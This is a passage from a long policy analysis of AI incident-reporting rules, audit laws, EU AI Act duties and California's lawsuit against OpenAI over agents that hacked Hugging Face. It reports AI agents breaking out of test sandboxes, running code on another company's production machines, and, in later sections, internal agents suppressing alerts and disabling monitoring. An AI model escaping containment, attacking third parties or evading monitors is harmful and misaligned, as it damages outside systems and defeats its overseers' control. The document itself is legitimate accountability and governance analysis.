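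OpenAI could contest this in two ways, though neither argument is very convincing. First, it could argue that stealing test answers was not serious enough. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident covers death and serious damage to health, property, critical infrastructure or the environment, along with breaches of fundamental-rights law, but does not list cyberattacks separately. However, the Code expressly sets a deadline for reporting cyberattacks, and the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. Second, OpenAI could argue that the research model behind most of the attacking agents was never on the European market. But the rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public.

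An EU report must also contain far more than a Californian one, including who was affected, the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action. Under the Code, signatories look for incidents they may have missed, for example by following press coverage and giving outsiders a way to report problems. This search should find notices like Hugging Face's of 16 July, which described an attack by an unidentified AI agent.

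| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does the Hugging Face attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, any appropriate authority | Only if the deception clause applies |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours | Attorney general | Probably |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Only if the deception clause applies |
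| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | Probably |

A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, according to KQED. This does not show whether the EU AI Office was one of them.

### Proposals to change the rules

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI proposed changes to California's SB 53 on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which described OpenAI as the first major lab to do so.

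OpenAI's request, unlike the other, was about monitoring models before release. In a post quoted by Engadget, OpenAI defined the incidents developers should watch for as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger security throughout a model's development. The quoted passage does not ask the state to add such conduct to the list of reportable incidents. If lawmakers adopted only that wording, a developer might have to detect another attack like the Hugging Face one without having to report it to anyone.

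The definition would be worth borrowing for reporting, though, because it doesn't require injuries or a billion dollars in damage, and it covers models before release. It might miss an agent that took over a website without touching anything confidential, but lawmakers could fix that by removing the second half of the definition.

Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, objected that the added costs would fall hardest on smaller developers and could become a "moat" around OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that OpenAI had made much the same argument a year earlier, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not. Kimura also said the protections might be necessary. His company specialises in AI control systems, so it would presumably gain customers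 from the rule.

SB 53 already separates large frontier developers from smaller ones by revenue, which mostly answers Kimura's objection. If the monitoring duty applied only to large frontier developers, an independent start-up below the revenue line would be exempt, and the burden would fall on companies such as Meta and xAI, which can afford it. The objection would become serious if California later extended the duty to smaller developers. Reporting is also far cheaper than monitoring, so cost is a poor reason to leave the list of incidents as it is.

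Anthropic's witness at the August hearing, Kyla Guru, pointed out a separate gap. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents that involve less powerful models. She suggested reconsidering the amount of training computation that brings a model under the law. Capability would be the better test for this purpose, since an attack like the one on Hugging Face does the same harm however much computation went into training the model.

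OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico doubted that the changes could pass in time. They apparently did not pass, since Ziosi and the rest of the Carnegie group still treated incident reporting as unfinished work in their November report.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would go further. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, it would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with four triggers for reporting, three of which require no harm. If the bill became law, SB 53 would let California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with the federal rule in place of compliance with the state's. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rule would also violate California law. But the federal rule would not have to require developers to send their reports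 to California, so the state could receive fewer reports, even with a better definition of an incident.

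## Audits, regulators and fines under other laws and the White House accord

New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, including its requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports and its ban on misleading statements. The bigger differences are in who checks the documents. California mostly leaves that to its attorney general. New York is setting up a specialist office, Illinois will make developers hire an auditor, and the European Commission can test a model itself.

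| Regime | Document owed | Who receives it | Who checks it | If it is false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Framework; transparency report; summaries of risk from internal use; disclosure statement | The public gets the first two; a state office gets the others | The office can, but has no duty to verify the framework or transparency report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for the disclosure statement |
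| Illinois's SB 315, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | The same four, plus a yearly audit report | The public and the state get a redacted audit report; otherwise much as in New York | An auditor the developer hires | The same amounts as in New York |
| California's SB 813, with criteria due by 2028 | A yearly report by each state-designated verification organisation on its own methods | A state agency and the legislature | The agency | The organisation could lose its designation |
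| California's AB 1405, from 2029 | An auditor's report, if a company commissions an audit | The audited company | The state can investigate complaints about auditors | The auditor could lose its registration |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Framework and Model Report; technical documentation on request | The EU AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | The AI Office, which can demand information and test the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
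| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | No document by law; companies promise internal controls and an outside auditor | Unclear | The outside auditor | No legal penalty |

### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert. The frameworks and transparency reports it requires are nearly identical to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of ten subjects, while California asks only how it "approaches" them. OpenAI's statement that it "may" consult outside experts would do little to meet New York's requirement. A court might give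 the difference in wording little weight, though, and New York still lets developers decide what to promise.

The new office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will send it confidential summaries of the risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another schedule it accepts. They will also send it incident reports. The time limit for reporting can start once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, even if it has not formally decided that one did.

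Developers don't have to send the office their frameworks, so its staff will have to read them on company websites. But under the Act the office can make rules, including rules that require developers to submit their frameworks and provide further information after an incident. This power could be New York's most useful addition to the Californian model. If developers find a gap in the reporting rules, the office may be able to close it without waiting for the legislature. Developers also fund the office, so it doesn't depend entirely on the state budget for staff.

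A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and every large developer must name three contacts. The first contact answers the state's questions but may have had no part in the company's safety decisions. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. The office can impose this penalty itself after a hearing, but the attorney general has to go to court for anything more serious.

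The Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. After an accident like the ones in Irregular's test environments, a developer could blame its contractor. But the clause is about harm, so it gives a developer no obvious defence for publishing a false report.

New York does not require an audit. A New York State Senate bill proposed by state senator Andrew Gounardes would have outsiders verify that developers follow their frameworks, though developers would still hire the verifiers. His separate bill of 15 May (New York State Senate, 2026) would set minimum standards for the frameworks, so it would do more than the first about companies that promise very little.

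### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, a frontier AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law is otherwise similar to California's and New York's, and that it bars Illinois cities and counties from making their own rules.

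The audit covers the duties in one part of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, including following the framework, publishing accurate transparency reports, sending the state summaries of internal risk and not misleading the public. The duty to report incidents is in a different part. Every framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor would have to consider that, but would not necessarily have to decide whether the developer should have reported a particular event.

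The auditor must write a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", describing any material departures and the reasons for them. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real power. It lists everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it, so it names at least one person who vouches for the conclusions, which most system cards don't do.

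Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The Act gives officials access to the report on request, but still "with redactions". The auditor can therefore see material that the regulator cannot demand under this provision. The attorney general might obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue. Giving officials the unredacted report would make more sense, since the Act already exempts any such copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests.

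Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. The auditor does verify compliance independently, but against a framework that the company wrote.

Illinois has made it difficult for developers to use a weaker federal law to avoid the audit. A developer can satisfy the Act by following federal rules that the state has approved, but the state may approve only rules that require an independent audit at least substantially equivalent to the Act's.

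### What an auditor could verify

A regulator reading a safety report can check that it covers every required subject and compare it with the company's other statements. These checks are enough to catch a contradiction like the one over Astra's monitoring, but not an exception that the company leaves out of every document.

An auditor could ask for the monitoring settings and a sample of the logs to see which requests the system had checked. The auditor could also compare the timestamps on alerts and pauses to see whether OpenAI's staff had followed the company's 30-minute rule for pausing after a security alert. A reader could not establish either from a system card.

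An auditor could read the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on a release, see who approved the release and, if they disagreed with the group, ask why. It could compare the published test scores with the original records, including runs the developer left out. It could also find out whether the developer had assessed internal use but failed to summarise the assessment for the state.

The Illinois Act gives auditors access to "materials" but does not mention access to the model, so an auditor may have to check the records of a test without repeating it. Developers can also make auditors work on company premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who leaves without evidence may struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. California's AB 1405, by contrast, requires auditors to keep supporting documents for ten years.

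### When a developer chooses its auditor

Illinois lets the developer select and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest corruption, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. The Act does not require developers to change auditors periodically or explain why they dismissed one, and it does not penalize auditors for poor work.

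Evidence from another industry suggests that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors is a serious problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other people repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

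The size of the effect might be very different for AI companies, because they are more visible than factories in Gujarat and a framework is harder to measure than smoke, but the incentive is the same. Illinois could adopt part of the remedy fairly easily. Its emergency management agency will already be collecting fees from developers, so it could also collect the audit fee and choose the auditor. The main obstacle is the shortage of qualified organisations without ties to the companies.

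California has written stricter rules on independence, although it does not require an audit. The new law, published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from reviewing their own work, including any system or process they operated for the company. Irregular therefore could not audit a developer's controls over test environments that Irregular had run. Auditors may not look for a job with the company during the audit, and anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months may not work on the audit. Lawmakers dropped a provision in an earlier version that would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for a year after an audit. Accounting firms can follow their own professional standards instead.

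From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law, but SB 53 does not require developers to buy such an audit. An auditor's report goes to the company, which does not have to publish it or send it to the state. Reviews like METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports may fall outside the registry, since METR assesses the company's reasoning about risk rather than its compliance with a statute.

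SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed with AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, mainly prepares for later rules. By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls this a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessments. But the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations.

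An audit could still matter in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI model, SB 813 makes the fact that an audit met the state's standards relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives companies a reason to commission audits voluntarily, and perhaps to prefer lenient auditors. MLex (2026) expects the two laws to lead to compulsory audits.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump described it as "morally binding".

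If companies choose their own auditors under the accord, it has the same weakness as Illinois's law, and it lacks that law's signed public report and the attorney general's power to sue. However, the accord applies to its signatories across the country, and they do not have to wait until 2028. OpenAI already had a board committee on safety, so the auditor may be the larger change for that company.

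It is unclear who would receive an auditor's findings. Trump said at the signing that he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). Clayton could presumably ask the companies for their audit reports, but the accord gives him no legal power to compel them. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor could still violate other laws, including SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

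### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers whether or not their own frameworks include them. It applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale.

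The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act sets no revenue threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not present a systemic risk, and the Commission decides.

Providers of these models have four main duties:

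- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on from attack.

They also have duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data.

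Article 55 sets out the four duties but leaves out most of the practical detail, which is in the Code of Practice published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Otherwise, the company must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that had signed all three by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and the Commission warned in its July 2025 guidelines that companies outside the Code might receive more requests for information.

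### What goes into a Model Report

A company that has signed the safety chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. If it is acting in good faith and needs longer, it can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

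Much of the Model Report's content also appears in system cards, including a description of the model, test results and safeguards. The report must also contain samples of what testers asked the model and how it responded, reports by outside evaluators, and a justification if no independent evaluator took part. The AI Office receives it without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The office will get considerably more information from the report than Illinois officials will get from an audit.

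The most valuable part may be the explanation for going ahead. The company has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, how much safety margin it has left and when its reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. For Astra, the AI Office should learn a good deal from an adequate account about the role of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a role that OpenAI does not have to reveal in its public card.

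The company does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model, and the Code does not require officials to verify each report. The public may see only a summary, which the company must publish if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Dividing responsibility inside the company

In Commitment 8 of the Code, companies agree to define responsibility for risk at every level of the organisation, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

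| Responsibility | Who might hold it | What that person or body does |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or other independent body | Supervises how the company manages systemic risk |
| Ownership | Senior executives and the managers below them | Manage the risks from the models they develop or release |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer | Helps the risk owners and checks their work |
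| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Tells the overseers whether the system works |

The executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run research, product development or other core business that creates the risk. This separation is sensible, but most of the frameworks SaferAI researchers graded in 2025 did not provide for a dedicated risk executive.

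Companies also promise to encourage a healthy attitude to risk, for example by letting staff challenge decisions and not retaliating against people who raise concerns with the authorities. These promises are harder to check than an organisation chart, but an anonymous staff survey would provide some evidence.

Commitment 8 would help the Commission find the right executive to question after something goes wrong. It does not make that executive personally liable, and the legal duty stays with the provider. It also does not require the provider to record who wrote each claim in a Model Report. If an outside evaluator supplied a false result and three internal teams repeated it, the provider would still have to work out who should have noticed.

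### What the Commission can do

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not use its main enforcement powers until 2 August 2026.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to formally request documents or information from a company. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company beforehand. The Act does not require the Commission to publish its requests, so a company could spend months answering questions before anyone else learned of the request.

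If a company's answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can also use this power to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office has clearer authority to examine the model than an Illinois auditor does, though the auditor routinely gets access to more of a company's paperwork.

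The Commission can then ask the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access or gives misleading answers. The provider has a right to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission fines it, and can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

Submitting a false Model Report is not automatically an offence, because the Code is voluntary and the fine for misleading information applies to answers to a formal request. If the report concealed a failure to assess a risk, the Commission could fine the company for that failure. Otherwise, the Commission's simplest course might be to formally request the same information, so that a second false answer would clearly break the law.

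### Companies that modify or use a model

When a bank builds an assistant on another company's model, the developer keeps its duties for the model and the bank is responsible for the assistant. The developer must give the bank enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. If the bank thinks the developer has broken the EU AI Act, it can complain to the AI Office. SB 53 gives business customers no special complaint procedure.

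Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a model trained with exactly 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning on a company's own documents would use far less. A company that exceeded the threshold with a systemic-risk model would have to notify the Commission and meet the four duties itself.

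The amount of computing is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. Someone could remove a model's safeguards using a tiny fraction of the threshold and not become its provider under this test. The original developer would still have to consider foreseeable misuse in its own risk assessment, which offers some protection. But the developer that built the safeguards would have more duties under this part of the law than the person who removed them.

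Companies that only use an AI system, which the Act calls deployers, have duties that depend on what they use it for. For high-risk purposes such as recruitment, they must follow the supplier's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor how the system performs. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). National authorities supervise most of these companies, while the Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

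### How the fines compare

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $40 billion. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or about 13 minutes' revenue. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. A repeat violation in New York or Illinois could cost up to $3 million, or about 40 minutes' revenue.

The gap is much smaller for smaller companies. At $500 million in turnover, where SB 53's penalties begin to apply, the EU's 3% ceiling would be $15 million, 15 times SB 53's maximum. The EU's alternative ceiling of €15 million would apply if that were larger.

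Deterrence depends on the fine a company expects and its chance of being caught, so the EU's higher maximum does not necessarily deter companies 1,200 times as well. A typical fine may be below the maximum, because the Commission must take account of how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. If the chance of being caught were one in a thousand and every company caught paid the maximum, the expected EU penalty would be only $1.2 million, slightly more than a $1 million fine that a company was sure to pay. An auditor who finds most violations could therefore make a small fine more effective, although a fine can also be too small for detection to matter much.

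The benefit of breaking the rule matters too. If skipping an assessment let the $40 billion company release a model a week early, and this raised that week's revenue by 1%, the company would take in about $7.7 million more, well above SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. A company might still do the assessment because a public finding of a violation could drive away customers or persuade staff to leave.

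Orders to change or withdraw a product can cost more than fines. If the company earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU and the Commission ordered it to withdraw all its products there, it would lose $1.2 billion in revenue in about eight weeks.

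## Lawsuits and investigations over misleading safety statements

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under two general laws, one that bans unfair competition and one that lets the state stop a public nuisance. A developer could comply with every AI reporting law and still have to defend its safety statements under laws like these.

### What makes a safety statement deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, set out the usual American test for deception in 1983. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

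California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent, the attorney general only has to show that it was likely to deceive members of the public. In an ordinary fraud case, a victim must show that the speaker knew the statement was false and that the victim relied on it.

Private plaintiffs face a stricter rule. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a person who sues under this law over misleading advertising must have relied on it and lost money or property. A ChatGPT subscriber who had never opened a system card could hardly sue over a false sentence in it, but the attorney general could, even without finding a customer who had read the sentence. Few customers read system cards, so this difference probably determines who can bring most cases of this kind.

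OpenAI could object that a safety report is not an advertisement, and that the US Constitution protects statements on public issues more strongly than commercial speech. Nike tried a similar defence in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), after it used press releases and letters to universities to answer criticism of its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court treated those statements as commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. A system card that OpenAI publishes with a new product fits that description fairly well, though a research paper on alignment might not.

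The state may find it harder to show that the statements were material. Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft emails may not care how securely OpenAI isolates an unreleased model, though a hospital that lets OpenAI's agents into its network has more reason to care.

### Facts, opinions and vague promises

Courts treat a sentence differently depending on how definite it is. OpenAI's documents from 2026 provide an example of each main kind.

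| Sentence or phrase | Kind | What would make it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| "Astra refuses 91.5% of requests" | Fact | A different test result, or a description of the test that gives a false impression |
| Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | Opinion | OpenAI did not believe it, or left out facts that undercut its basis |
| OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts | Vague promise | Very little, unless OpenAI had already decided never to ask any |

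In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court gave the best-known account of when an opinion is misleading. A sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But a reader can reasonably assume that the speaker made some appropriate inquiry first, so an opinion can mislead if the speaker hides that it made none. By that reasoning, OpenAI could be wrong about Astra's safeguards without deceiving anyone, but the same statement would be misleading if OpenAI had published it without testing them.

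Courts also excuse boasts that no reasonable person would take literally, which lawyers call puffery. In a 2003 case about satellite television, a California appeals court decided that "crystal clear" video was puffery, but that a promise of 50 channels was a claim customers could check. A developer's claim of "robust monitoring" is closer to "crystal clear", while a claim to monitor "all tool-using inference" is closer to the promise of 50 channels. Consumer law therefore has the same weakness as SB 53, because a developer faces less legal risk when its statements are vague.

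A company can put a fact and a judgement in the same sentence. OpenAI told Fortune in February that GPT-5.3-Codex had "completed our full testing and governance process" and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". Internal records could prove or disprove the first claim. The second literally describes test results, but many readers would take it to mean that the model lacked those capabilities.

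### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and made it public the next day, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. He sued the company less than seven weeks later.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation it controls. It also lists 100 "Does", placeholders that let the state add other people or companies later. The state alleges that OpenAI gave the public four main assurances, and that all of them were misleading.

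| Assurance, in the state's description | Evidence the state offers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ran its experimental tests under "strict control" and with "constant oversight" | In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI monitored its models robustly | The same missed signs; later, agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off |
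| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage | Agents broke out; OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI deliberately removed protections from experimental models and kept testing after warnings |

No court has ruled on these allegations. In the complaint's introduction, the state paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, but the exact words will matter a great deal. A statement that OpenAI watched every test is a factual claim that its own records could contradict, while a statement that it aimed to do so describes a goal.

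The state's strongest claim looks like the one about constant oversight. OpenAI conceded in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. If it had previously told the public that it oversaw those runs constantly, that statement was untrue. The parties may still argue about what counts as oversight. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test. A company could call that constant oversight even though a customer might take the phrase to mean that a person is watching.

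OpenAI can defend the missing safeguards more easily, because a developer learns little about how well a model can hack if a filter blocks its attempts. But removing the filter makes the sandbox more important, and the state alleges that OpenAI used a "flawed and exploitable" sandbox even though it knew its models were dangerous.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. According to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had found no other incident as severe. But even minor escapes would count against a claim that the sandboxes were secure, particularly if many came before OpenAI made the claim.

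According to the Associated Press, Bonta's evidence about disabled monitoring includes a report from early October in which OpenAI disclosed that internal agents could suppress alerts. It also includes research published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These publications don't show that an assurance from the spring was misleading, unless the same weaknesses already existed then.

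The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI briefed the office but handed over few documents. The 2025 agreement with Bonta's office requires OpenAI to provide timely information about its operations, so a refusal could also violate that agreement.

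### The legal claims and what the state wants

The unfair competition claim covers OpenAI's conduct as well as its statements. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes allegations of "deficient safety procedures", testing a dangerous product without oversight, and misleading statements. The state also objects that agents got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI could therefore lose this claim even if it successfully defends its statements.

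The nuisance claim does not depend on any statement. Under California law, a public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the danger unsafe testing creates for companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its usefulness to society.

California has won a case on this theory before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta likewise alleges that OpenAI knew of the danger. But the lead was already in people's houses, whereas most of the harm in the OpenAI case has not happened yet. OpenAI can also argue that it has fixed the worst problems since July. The lead paint case also took almost two decades, from the first complaint in 2000 to a settlement in 2019.

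The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits. It is also seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the maximum civil penalties would total $400,000.

Courts can count many more violations than there are misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The trial court had found well over 100,000 violations by counting individual communications. If a court counted each Californian who saw a misleading OpenAI statement as a violation, a million readers would bring the maximum penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant.

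The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance section of the Civil Code. SB 53 appears in neither the caption nor the state's opening summary of the case. The state could still rely on it, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" business practice. But Bonta has good reasons to put the older law first:

| | SB 53's ban on misleading statements | Unfair Competition Law |
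|---|---|---|
| Subject | Catastrophic risk, or compliance with the developer's framework | Any business practice |
| Honest and reasonable mistakes | Exempt | No general exemption |
| Earliest conduct it can reach | January 2026 | Normally four years before the suit |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $2,500 |

The older law also weakens the protection a developer gets from keeping two frameworks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If OpenAI told customers that it followed a policy, and it did not, the statement was misleading even if the policy appeared only in a voluntary document. (Breaking a policy that nobody outside the company had heard of would not deceive anyone.)

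### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri complained that the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem all the major AI labs had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

The factual part of this is largely right, since models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into real systems during tests in 2026. But those incidents don't make OpenAI's assurances true, and they may even help the state, which has to persuade a court that the attack was foreseeable.

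A US court rejected a similar defence in a 1932 negligence case, described in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), about a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. California has not brought a negligence claim, so the tugboat case would not bind the court here. Its reasoning still suggests that OpenAI will need to explain why its controls were reasonable, not just show that they were typical.

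The complaint about being singled out may be stronger as a question of fairness. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office said it is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. MediaPost reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California acted, seeking to halt further AI development.

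OpenAI has so far made its case in press statements. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal response may not come until mid-December. The company could begin by arguing that the state has no valid claim even if every allegation is true.

If the case proceeds, the two sides will have to exchange evidence. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that this exchange could produce a fuller account of what happened, and that a judge could also order better monitoring. Outsiders might then learn who read the warnings in June and who decided to continue, questions that METR and Redwood had not agreed to investigate. But a settlement before trial could keep most of that evidence private.

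### The other states and the FTC

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 3 August, well before California sued. They warned that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). All fifteen are Republicans and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat, so the pressure on OpenAI comes from both parties.

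The letter describes careless testing in detail but does not identify a particular false statement, so it is a weak basis for a deception case. Its most useful demand is probably that OpenAI preserve evidence in eleven categories, including staff concerns about testing safeguards and recommendations for more human monitoring. If OpenAI destroyed such records and a lawsuit followed, a court could punish it for that. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI not to retaliate against whistleblowers.

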